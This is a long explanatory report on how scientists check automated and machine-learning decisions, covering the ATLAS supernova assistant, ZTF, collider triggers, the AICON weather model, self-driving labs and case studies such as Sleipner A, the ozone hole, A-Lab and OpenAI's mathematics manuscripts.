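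People can also learn from AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work they could not do before. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI. Both findings are self-reported, and nobody tested what the developers could do without AI.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term *skill reallocation*. An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame for growths can focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They compare this change to those brought by calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the system is unavailable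 or misleading.

Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often the system is on. Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, as the randomised trials found, and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit if the system is on for more than about 43% of procedures. If the 8.1 points are a gain over doctors who had already lost those 6.0, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the gain over the original level is only 2.1 points, and the system must be on for more than about 74% of procedures.

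The calculation covers times when the system is unavailable but not times when its output is misleading, and the two require different skills. A programmer can forget the exact syntax of a command, because a mistake produces an error message and the correct form is easy to look up. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for that reason. Developers still need to be able to find errors in code so they can check what the assistant has written, and this was the skill in which the assisted group fell furthest behind. An astronomer can safely forget how to point a telescope by hand if a technician can still do it, but an observatory that wants her to catch the classifier's mistakes has to make sure she can still recognise a camera flaw.

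Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling routine work or simulation with the system off. Both measures reduce efficiency somewhat. If a hospital believes its system outperforms unaided clinicians, turning it off for routine work also means giving some patients what it believes is worse care so that staff can practise. Simulation avoids this problem, as does practising on archived cases with known answers, such as an observatory's old images whose true classes have been established.

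## Systems in use in observatories, colliders, weather services and laboratories

Astronomers on the ATLAS sky survey let software discard most of their candidates and have published an unusually full account of how they decide what it may discard. ATLAS, the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System, is a network of small telescopes that NASA funds to find dangerous asteroids, but its images also show supernovae (exploding stars). Smith, Smartt and colleagues (2020) reported in *Design and Operation of the ATLAS Transient Science Server* that the first two telescopes produced 10 to 20 million detections a night. The vast majority were not real objects, and the filtering typically left 10 to 15 likely supernovae.

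### The ATLAS Virtual Research Assistant

Until August 2024, people did the last part of the filtering for the ATLAS sky survey by eye. *The ATLAS Virtual Research Assistant* (Stevance, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier steps. Software kept an object only if it had at least three good detections in one night, removed known variable stars, and scored each remaining image from 0 to 1 for how real it looked. Anything below 0.2 went onto a list labelled "garbage", and people inspected the rest. Between late March and mid-August 2024 they looked at 40,802 alerts, nearly 300 a day. Only 5.5% were the real events outside our galaxy that the team wanted. Nearly 90% were image faults or stars that had moved since the team made its reference pictures. The checking took several hours a day, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tool developed at Oxford helps astronomers find supernovae*.

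Raising the score threshold above 0.2 would not have helped much, because an inspector who checked the alerts in order of score had to go through 60% of the list to find 99% of the wanted events.

Stevance and colleagues first asked the most experienced inspectors what questions they asked themselves and which data they used to answer them. Three questions mattered in the first days: whether the object was real, whether it was in our galaxy, and whether it was changing fast. The inspectors rarely considered the type of explosion, because the early data are usually too sparse to identify it. The team trained classifiers for the first two questions and left out the third, which is harder to define and measure. The classifiers are sets of decision trees that use measurements the inspectors relied on, such as earlier detections at the same spot and how much the position shifts between exposures.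 About 14,400 labelled alerts were enough to train the first-day versions.

Each alert gets a "real" score *r* and a "galactic" score *g*, both between 0 and 1. The ideal alert has *r* = 1 and *g* = 0, and the assistant ranks every alert by its distance from that ideal:

score = 10 × (1 − √((1 − *r*)² + (0.5*g*)²) / √1.25)

Dividing by √1.25, the largest possible distance, makes the scores range from 0 to 10. The factor 0.5 halves the weight of the galactic score, because the team considers mistaking a star in our galaxy for a distant explosion less serious than mistaking an image fault for a real object. People inspect alerts that score above 7. An alert that is certainly real can therefore have a galactic score of up to 0.67 and still reach an inspector, while one that is certainly extragalactic needs a real score of at least 0.66.

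| Alert | *r* | *g* | Score | What the rules do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2018cow, a rare fast explosion | 0.990 | 0.006 | 9.90 | Send it to an inspector |
| AT2024eju, the visible light of an X-ray flash | 0.728 | 0.400 | 6.99 | Wait for more data |
| A certain flare in our galaxy (invented) | 1 | 1 | 5.53 | Put it on a separate, less urgent list |
| AT2024lwd, a real extragalactic event | 0.082 | 0.990 | 0.67 | Discard it |

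The last row shows a mistake that Stevance and colleagues found while testing the rules on past alerts. They could trace its cause because the classifiers use named measurements. The telescopes had detected the object once, then missed it for ten days as the waxing moon brightened the sky, and its measured positions were unusually scattered. The team judged this combination unlikely and changed nothing.

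The assistant discards an alert on the first day if it scores below 1, after a telescope's second visit if its highest score is below 2, and from the third visit on if its average score is below 3. Alerts between the limits wait, and each new visit updates their scores. If one is still undecided after 15 days, a person looks at it, because the team doesn't trust the classifiers beyond the period they were trained on. People look at every object closer than 100 megaparsecs (about 326 million light years), whatever its score. The cost rule would support this if missing a nearby explosion is a greater loss than missing a distant one.

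The team's *Eyeballer Cheat Sheet* tells the inspector on duty to check nearby objects immediately, other extragalactic candidates within an hour and galactic ones within a day or two, though nobody has to set an alarm to do this at night. Unsure inspectors can "snooze" an alert until the telescopes have observed that part of the sky again. They can therefore still answer "I don't know", which people in the film-question experiments mostly stopped doing once they had a machine's advice.

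The limits have moved as the team gained experience. According to its *Change History*, the inspection threshold rose from 4 to 7.5 in February 2025 and fell to 7 in March, while the first-day discard limit dropped from 1.5 to 1. People saw less of the list, but the software also needed a lower score before it threw anything away at first sight. (The classifiers changed too, so a score of 4 in 2024 doesn't mean quite the same as a 4 in 2025.)

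Since December 2024, the assistant has also been able to point the one-metre Lesedi telescope in South Africa at its most promising candidates before anyone has reviewed them, and these observations have confirmed new supernovae.

### Counting the events that nobody saw

Between 4 April and 10 June 2025, 16,938 alerts entered the list, and the assistant discarded 85% of them. In one week, blurred images produced 7,516 alerts, of which it discarded 91.5%. Excluding that week, it discarded about 80%, almost exactly what the team had predicted from its tests.

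Stevance and colleagues estimate that under 0.08% of follow-up opportunities were lost, based on a single supernova. Survey teams report new events to a public register, and when another team reports an object on ATLAS's list, the assistant raises the object's score to 10. This rescued 164 alerts in those ten weeks. Most would have passed the threshold later anyway, but 34 would not. Of those 34, 14 were duplicates, stars in our galaxy or a probable fault, and 20 were real. The team thought only one of the 20, SN 2025hkm, might have been worth observing further.

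One event is 0.079% of the extragalactic events in that period, which implies a total of about 1,270. Counting all 20 would give about 1.6%. The University of Oxford's statement that the assistant missed fewer than 0.08% of real supernova alerts is therefore too strong, because the figure depends on which events the team considered worth telescope time. The figure is also uncertain, because a true rate of 0.2% could easily have produced just one loss in ten weeks. However, the assistant never discarded SN 2025hkm. The supernova's score stayed around 6.6, so a person would have seen it after 15 days, too late for early observations but in time to record it.

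More seriously, the team knows of these misses only because somebody else found the objects. If ATLAS alone detected an explosion and the software discarded it, the event would not appear in any of these figures. Every Friday an automatic report lists the number of alerts, the share that people inspected and the possible misses, and another program compares the week's discards with the public register. In spring 2025 that comparison found real events among the discards, but people had put them there by mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how often the inspectors missed events before the team began using the software, so it is unclear whether the software misses them more or less often than the inspectors did.

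Data labelled "garbage" stay in the database, so the team could also look for unseen misses by checking a random sample of the discards. There were about 14,400 in those ten weeks. If someone checked 720 of them, or 11 a day, and found nothing real, the team could be 95% confident that the discards contained fewer than about 60 real events. But 60 would be nearly 5% of all real events. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 3,300 checks, or 49 a day, which would cancel much of the saving. Random checks of a practical size can therefore rule out a serious fault in the software, but they cannot confirm a loss rate as low as 0.08%.

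Comparing two surveys takes less work and also gives an estimate of how many explosions were missed. Suppose ATLAS finds 1,000 explosions and another survey of the same sky finds 500, of which 490 are among ATLAS's 1,000. If the two surveys miss events independently, ATLAS finds about 98% of all explosions, so there were about 1,020, including about ten that neither survey found. The true number would probably be higher, because explosions that are faint or close to a bright galaxy are hard for both surveys to detect. A third method is to plant copies of known explosions in the data and count how many are detected, but this only tests for kinds of event that astronomers already know.

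Changes in equipment can also make the results of a careful test unreliable. A fifth telescope, on Tenerife, joined ATLAS on 23 June 2025, two weeks after the period that gave the 85% figure. The team's *ATLAS TDO Notes* record that weekly alerts at least doubled and that many scores rose from very low to middling, because the assistant had never trained on that telescope's images. On 19 August a failure put about 40,000 false alerts on the list with high scores, as many as people used to inspect in four and a half months. An error of that kind is hard to overlook because inspectors see the false alerts. If the new telescope had instead caused real explosions to score below the discard limit, inspectors could easily have missed the error, because they would only have seen fewer alerts.

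Retraining can pass errors from one version of a system to the next. Of the 14,400 alerts used to train the first-day classifiers, 1,600 were labelled "auto-garbage" because an earlier version of the assistant had discarded them. The team re-inspected some alerts with doubtful-looking labels, but any real event still labelled "auto-garbage" would have trained the new version to repeat the mistake.

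### From discovery to publication without a person

At ATLAS, a person still decides which candidates are real, but the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey in California, has removed that step for some bright events. *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A filter reduces the night's alerts to a list of candidates, and a classifier called BTSbot picks out the likely bright explosions. Software reports them to the public register and requests a spectrum from a robotic telescope at Palomar. Another program, SNIascore, analyses the spectrum and publishes the classification if it identifies the object with high confidence as a type Ia supernova, the common kind that cosmologists use to measure distances.

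The supernova SN 2023tyk went through the whole chain with no human action, and more than 200 others have since done the same. The survey took over five years to reach this point, under favourable conditions. Bright objects are easy to see, the telescope is small and dedicated to such work, and the final program publishes only one familiar class, when its confidence is high. A wrong request wastes some telescope time, and other astronomers can correct a wrong entry in the register.

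Speed is one reason to automate further, because some of the physics of an explosion is visible only at the start. A version of BTSbot for nearby objects got the Swift space telescope observing a new supernova six minutes after the automated discovery. For collisions of neutron stars, researchers often still get phone calls at any hour telling them to go to their computers, which Rehemtulla and colleagues call extraordinarily disruptive.

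The other reason is the volume of alerts. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began its ten-year survey on 30 June 2026. Astronomers had planned for about ten million alerts a night. In February, before the survey began, the observatory sent out 800,000 in one night (Live Science, *Vera C. Rubin Observatory sends scientists 800,000 alerts in just one night*). UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) now puts the figure at up to seven million a night. A person spending five seconds on each of seven million alerts would need about 9,700 hours. The best classifiers separate real objects from image faults with more than 99% accuracy, but a 1% error rate would still mean 70,000 misclassified alerts a night.

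Automatic requests for spectra can miss unknown kinds of event. Spectrographs are scarce, so Rehemtulla and colleagues want these requests to have high purity, meaning that nearly every object chosen turns out to be of interest. The easiest way to achieve this is to choose objects that closely resemble past successes, which leaves new kinds of event without spectra. Most Rubin discoveries will have no spectrum in any case, so there will be fewer confirmed classifications to check the classifiers against.

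Checking only whether an object is real and outside the galaxy, as ATLAS does, may be less likely to miss a new kind of explosion than sorting explosions by type, because a new kind would still meet both criteria. The team scored nine rare events from past years, and eight passed the inspection threshold. The ninth, AT2024eju, fell short by about 0.01, and a human inspector had also at first taken it for an object in our galaxy. Astronomers already knew about all nine, so the test shows only that the method can handle rare events, not that it can handle unknown kinds.

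Anomaly detectors, which look for anything unlike the rest, are a more direct remedy. Rehemtulla and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most of them only on simulated data, which lack the gaps and faults of a real stream. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026) is an attempt to search ZTF's actual alerts.

### Collider triggers

Particle physicists long ago stopped inspecting every collision. At the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, far more often than a detector can store the results. Each detector therefore has a *trigger*, a system that decides which crossings to record. In CMS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors, custom electronics make a first decision within about four microseconds from a coarse version of the data and keep at most about 100,000 crossings a second. Software then examines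 those more closely and keeps a few thousand a second. The trigger discards the data from all other crossings, so physicists cannot go back to them as astronomers on the ATLAS sky survey can with theirs.

Human judgement comes before and after the decision. Physicists write a "menu" of several hundred conditions, such as a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) above a certain momentum, and divide the recording capacity among them. They have to judge which physics matters most, because giving one search more capacity leaves less for others. To audit the menu, they record a small share of the crossings that pass looser conditions, and some crossings chosen at random. They also measure how often a condition selects events that an unrelated condition has already saved, which shows how many good events it would have missed.

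Random samples are even weaker here than at ATLAS. Suppose CMS saved 100 random crossings a second, or one in 400,000. The collider makes roughly one Higgs boson a second at full intensity, so the sample would include one about every five days, among about 40 million ordinary crossings. Physicists can use such a sample to check that the detector and trigger work, but they can't rely on it to reveal rare events that the menu leaves out.

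That gap led to triggers that detect anomalies. In 2024 CMS began recording data with AXOL1TL, a small neural network built into the first-stage electronics. It is an *autoencoder*, a type of network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary crossings compresses an unusual one badly, so the result can be used to measure how unusual a crossing is. AXOL1TL runs only the compressing half, which lets it score a crossing in about 50 billionths of a second. CMS physicists have also built CICADA, which treats the energy deposits in the detector as an image.

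An anomaly trigger doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what new physics would look like, but people still make the important decisions. They choose what data the network receives and the score above which it saves a crossing. They have no examples of unknown physics to calibrate against, so they set that score largely by how much recording capacity they can spare. An unusual crossing may also be the result of a detector fault. The anomaly trigger runs in addition to the ordinary trigger menu, so if it proves useless, the experiment loses some recording capacity but can still carry out all its planned searches.

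### AICON and the forecasters

Weather services keep their data and learn within days whether a forecast was right. Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, used both advantages when it introduced AICON, a machine-learning model of the global atmosphere. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that the model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025. For the next six months, forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and with other systems. AICON became fully operational on 2 March 2026, and its output is now part of the basis for official warnings.

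The purpose was partly to give the forecasters time to learn how the model behaves and to build trust in it. Few participants in the experiments on machine advice had that chance.

The forecasters found AICON about as good as ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe, and useful in daily work. However, it handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, sometimes gave mountains too much influence, and tended to underestimate strong winds. In a few extreme cases it underestimated the heaviest rain, but so did the other models. Göcke and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions, and nobody quantified them.

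AICON is weak in extremes because its developers trained it to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 100 km/h to one of two towns and 20 km/h to the other, and each town is equally likely to get the stronger winds. If the forecast is 60 km/h for both, the squared errors total 3,200 either way. If the forecast is 100 km/h for one town and 20 km/h for the other, the total is zero half the time and 12,800 the other half, an average of 6,400. The cautious forecast has half the average squared error, even though it predicts a storm in neither town. *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of weather models (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), describes the same smoothing in other AI models, along with tropical cyclones that are too weak. When Typhoon Sinlaku intensified in April 2026, AICON made it weaker than ICON did, and ICON's version was already weaker than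 the real storm.

A forecaster who knows that the model underpredicts wind in severe storms can raise the predicted wind when one is coming. This correction is the clearest contribution people still make to the forecast itself, and it requires months of watching the model. Forecasters also compare the model with others and decide when the danger justifies a warning. AI models can't fully replace physics-based ones yet, according to McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, because they produce only some of the quantities a weather service needs. The AI model AICON also starts each forecast from an analysis of current conditions produced by ICON, a physics-based model.

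The forecasters' assessment seems to have needed the statistical tests beside it, for two reasons. First, the forecasters looked mainly at the first three days, but one of AICON's faults appears only in forecasts more than about three days ahead, when it repeatedly produces unrealistically heavy rain at the same points along coasts. Second, successive AICON forecasts for the same day agree with each other more than ICON's do. Göcke and colleagues note that users can find this more trustworthy, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so the consistency could lead to over-reliance.

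Göcke and colleagues do not measure whether forecasters using AICON issue better warnings than could be produced from the model's output alone. A weather service could test this more easily than most employers could, by saving both the raw forecast and the forecaster's version and scoring each against the actual weather.

### Laboratories in which a model picks the next experiment

In some laboratories, a machine-learning model chooses what to try next. The chemist first sets the goal, such as a high yield, and the range of ingredients, temperatures and times the model may use. After a few initial experiments, the model predicts the yield of every untested combination and how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then picks the next experiment, the chemist or a robot runs it, and the result goes back into the model.

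A common rule is to add a multiple *k* of the uncertainty to each condition's predicted yield and try the condition with the highest total. Suppose the model predicts 70% for condition A, give or take 2 points, and 60% for condition B, give or take 15. With *k* = 1 the totals are 72 and 75, so the laboratory tries B, whose yield is less certain. With *k* = 0.5 they are 71 and 67.5, so it tries A. Somebody has to choose *k*, and a team with money for only five more reactions should usually choose a smaller *k* than a team that can run five hundred.

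In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger and colleagues (2020) ran such a loop for eight days. A robot carried out 688 experiments on mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water, varying ten things at once, and the best mixture was six times as active as the starting mixtures. In the opinion essay *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) attribute such successes to researchers who set the boundaries, interpreted the trends and changed direction when necessary. Chemists can also use route-planning software to check whether a model's proposed molecule can be made. What the robot has made also needs to be confirmed, and this led to a public dispute over one autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab.

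Few studies have measured whether the chemists' contribution improves the result. *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition When Joint Human-Robot Teams Perform Inorganic Chemical Experiments* (Duros and colleagues, 2019) did so for predictions of which conditions would make a large molybdenum compound crystallise. People alone were right 66.3% of the time, the algorithm alone 71.8%, and the two together 75.6%. This shows complementarity, but only for one compound and with a gain of less than four percentage points over the algorithm alone.

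Expert habits can also do harm. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied how chemists choose ingredients for a family of metal oxides. They found that 17% of the available amines (a class of nitrogen compounds) appeared in 79% of the reported products. They then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions and found that an ingredient's popularity was unrelated to its success. Models trained on a small set of random experiments also predicted better than those trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

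The two results are compatible if chemists help more by judging particular experiments than by narrowing the search in advance. When they restrict the search to what their field usually does, the model's results can never show that the restriction was a mistake. That drawback is acceptable if the limit prevents an explosion, but may not be if it only reflects custom.

A softer approach lets the chemist state a preference that fades as evidence comes in. In *πBO* (2022), Hvarfner and colleagues multiply the appeal of each candidate experiment by the chemist's preference for it, raised to the power *β*/*n*, where *n* is the number of experiments so far and *β* sets how long the preference lasts. If the chemist considers A twice as promising as B and *β* is 10, the preference still doubles A's appeal relative to B's at the tenth experiment, but adds only 7% by the hundredth. The search therefore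 needs fewer early experiments if the hunch is good, and can still find the answer after some delay if it is bad.

Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that young scientists who train in such laboratories will never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to question an automated result. They offer no measurements, but the coding trial gives their worry some support.

### Volume, speed, reversibility and auditing

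| System | Volume | Time to decide | After a wrong decision | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS assistant | Nearly 300 alerts a day in 2024 | Hours to days | The data remain, but the chance of early observations is gone | Weekly comparison with other surveys |
| ZTF bright events | 100,000 to a million alerts a night | Minutes, for the most urgent | Other astronomers can correct a published entry | Public reports and spectra |
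| Collider trigger | 40 million crossings a second | Microseconds | The data are gone | Random samples and overlapping conditions |
| AICON | Several global forecasts a day | Hours | Forecasters still have ICON's forecast | Comparison with the actual weather |
| Model-driven laboratory | A few to about a hundred experiments a day | Minutes to days | A chemist can run the experiment later | Repeat measurements |

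People stopped deciding individual cases because of high volume and short deadlines, but these don't show that the software decides well. Confidence in the software has to come from the last two columns. Mistakes at the collider are permanent, so physicists put most of their effort into the design and keep samples that are independent of the filter they want to test. The Deutscher Wetterdienst could keep the old model running beside the new one, so it could safely learn from daily use.

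Wrong rejections are also harder to notice than wrong selections. If a telescope turns to the wrong object, somebody notices the useless spectrum, but a wrong discard produces no result, so people find it only if they have arranged to look. Astronomers can compare ATLAS with other surveys, but a laboratory searching for a new material may be the only one in the world working on that mixture, in which case no outside report will reveal that its model wrongly rejected a promising condition. The laboratory can still detect such errors by using some of its capacity, perhaps 5%, for randomly chosen experiments.

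## Case reports of errors caught and missed

Random checks and comparisons between surveys can show how often a system errs. Reports on single failures are better at showing how an error got past people or how somebody stopped it. The first two cases below involve no machine learning, but the people in them had to decide whether to believe a computed result, as an astronomer using a classifier does.

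### The Sleipner A platform

In August 1991, the concrete base of a new Norwegian gas platform, Sleipner A, sank in a fjord while its builders were lowering it into the water. Nobody died. According to a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the impact at a depth of 220 metres registered 3.0 on the Richter scale, and the loss was about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of hollow concrete cells. Where three cells met, their walls enclosed a triangular gap called a tricell. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the cells were submerged. The water pressed on the walls, which had much less pressure on their other side. One of these walls broke under about 67 metres of water.

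The designers had calculated the forces by *finite element analysis*, which divides a structure into small blocks, approximates the stress in each with a simple formula, and solves the equations for all the blocks together. The blocks need to be small and regular where stress changes quickly, as it does near the ends of a tricell wall, but the designers divided the tricells poorly. Shear stress pushes one part of a wall to slide past the next. The analysis therefore underestimated this stress by 47%, which means the true stress was nearly twice the computed one.

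Because of that result, the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that hold concrete together against shear. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* reports that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if another set of steel bars had been about half a metre longer.

A hand calculation could have exposed the error. The water pushes evenly along a tricell wall, so the shear force at each end is half the load, or the pressure times half the span. At 67 metres, seawater exerts about 0.67 meganewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4 metres (a round figure for illustration), the force at each end is about 1.35 meganewtons per metre of height. An analysis that was 47% too low would have given about 0.7 meganewtons, so even a hand estimate that was 10% off would have exposed the discrepancy.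 NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, uses this same wall to recommend estimating forces by hand wherever possible. It adds that a computer is useful for calculating the bending in the wall, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the stiffness of the surrounding structure.

Two investigations blamed the design. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder, Norwegian Contractors, also commissioned full-scale tests of eight wall sections, which confirmed the cause. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) concludes that the inaccurate analysis coincided with a second error, an unfortunate arrangement of the steel. Another investigation identified a third factor: very thick concrete resists shear less well than its size would suggest. The 1997 paper calls for more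 teaching of basic structural mechanics, closer coordination between the preliminary design and the full computer analysis, and more robust ways of converting computed stresses into forces.

The program contained only rules that people had written, and the mistake was in the description of the wall that people gave it. A machine-learning model that predicted stresses from past designs could fail for other reasons, which might be harder to trace. The hand calculation would still expose a large error, because it relies on the balance of forces regardless of how the model reached its number.

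### The Antarctic ozone hole

According to people who worked on NASA's satellite ozone data, the software flagged readings below a set limit as suspect but kept them, and the team noticed. This contradicts the popular story that NASA missed the ozone hole because its software threw away readings that seemed impossibly low.

RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, draws on statements from two of the team's members, Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters. The team began processing the readings for October 1983 in August 1984 and saw a large increase in the number flagged. A sudden rise in strange values almost always means a faulty sensor, so the team compared the readings with measurements from the ground. The only Antarctic ground measurements publicly available in real time came from the South Pole and showed about 300 Dobson units (the usual measure of the ozone overhead), an unremarkable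 value. The satellite was right, but the comparison cast doubt on its readings. The team remained puzzled, because a broken sensor could not easily explain why the satellite's readings for the rest of the world were normal.

The British Antarctic Survey had measurements that would have helped, but they were not public and needed a good deal of human work. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* says that Jonathan Shanklin, who applied for a job there in 1977, spent much of his early time checking and correcting ozone data on sheets of paper. By 1984 his colleague Joe Farman had new instruments in Antarctica, which gave the same low readings as the year before. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, Farman's team was by then convinced that something dramatic was happening, although the Americans had reported nothing unusual. The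 team checked its records and found that ozone had dropped every spring for 20 years, with larger losses recently.

Farman and colleagues reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985. At a meeting in Prague that August, Bhartia showed a satellite image that revealed the size of the ozone hole. The data for the image were still available because the software had flagged the low ozone readings without deleting them.

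Expectation slowed both groups. The Americans looked first for a fault in the sensor, and the British did not publish until a second set of instruments had repeated the result. Both precautions were reasonable, since most strange readings are errors, but neither group had the other's data. The episode also suggests tracking how many readings a filter rejects as well as which ones, because one low reading could be noise but a sudden surge of them needs an explanation. The weekly report of discards in the ATLAS sky survey could reveal such a surge.

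### The model that made asthma look protective

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the same patient records to predict who would die of pneumonia, so that a hospital could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. One model was a neural network. Another produced written rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying.

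According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took the rule to the doctors on the project, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they admitted these patients immediately, sometimes to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

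A hypothetical example shows why the rule was both accurate and dangerous. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but intensive care cuts this to 5%, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. The records would then show a lower death rate for asthma patients, so a model that ranked them as safer would fit the records well. If a hospital used the model to send these patients home, 20% of them would die. Testing the model on more records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

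Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, argued that the neural network had probably learned the pattern too. The group could perhaps have removed the asthma problem from it, but Caruana (2017) worried that it might contain other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed. Pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment, for example, and so look safer than they are. The group decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, even if they were somewhat less accurate. One was logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds the weights up. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but a researcher could fix that by setting the weight to zero.

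About two decades later, researchers partly answered Caruana's question with a more accurate kind of readable model. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) lists other conditions that such a model treated as lowering the risk, including heart disease and a history of chest pain. He points out that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. Doctors deciding on that care need to know what would happen without it. Collecting data to train a model to predict this would require withholding treatment from people with asthma, which would be unethical.

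The doctors needed a readable model to catch this error, but readability alone was not enough. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what nearly everyone believes, and the doctors could then supply a fact about their own practice that was missing from the records. They might have missed a harmful rule that agreed with common belief.

### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses machine learning to plan experiments, robots to run them, and software to identify the products. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that in 17 days it made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%.

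The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, producing a pattern of peaks. Software then looks for the crystal structures that best explain the pattern. But according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine, an unfamiliar pattern may come from either a new material or a mixture of two known ones. Two metals can also occupy the same positions in a crystal at random, so a disordered variant of a known compound can look like a new, ordered one.

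A little over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a detailed critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. According to Chemistry World's summary, it concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The critics were chemists at Princeton and University College London who knew how to read diffraction patterns, and they could examine the evidence because the A-Lab team had shared its data. The referees at *Nature* could presumably have examined it too.

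Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied with further evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes both remarks).

In January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which explains that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They dropped "novel" from the paper's title, which now refers to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, which lowers the success rate to about 63%.

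By the team's own figures, the software was right in at least 90% of the 40 successes it reported. Helix gives a 12% rate of misattribution, which seems to count all five lost compounds out of 41. That overstates the known errors, since an inconclusive pattern does not prove the identification wrong, and the fifth compound dropped out for another reason. Referees assessed the re-analysis, but the figures still come from the original team. They also cover only the reported successes, so this check would not have found any successes that the software wrongly recorded as failures among the other 17 attempts.

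The robots finished the experiments in 17 days, but the dispute over what they had made lasted more than two years. The claim of novelty was the weaker one throughout. Diffraction software could not have settled it, because someone had to search the literature and decide whether a slightly different arrangement of known elements counts as a discovery.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and machine-checked proof

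On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

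None of the three withdrawn papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. The kernel would have rejected the sign error. A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false proof, and one such bug was discovered in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several kernels in different languages because two of them are unlikely to share a bug.

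About 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, but someone has to look at each one before treating it as certainly correct. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows why. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. The corollary is impressive in itself, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

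Even when code includes the main result, the formal statement of it can be wrong. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The real theorem concerns positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and cannot be proved. Adding a condition that no number can meet is a more dangerous mistake, because Lean will accept a proof of the resulting theorem even though it applies to no numbers.

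An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code. But the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong. It needs these definitions because the standard library, which human experts have checked, lacks some of the concepts.

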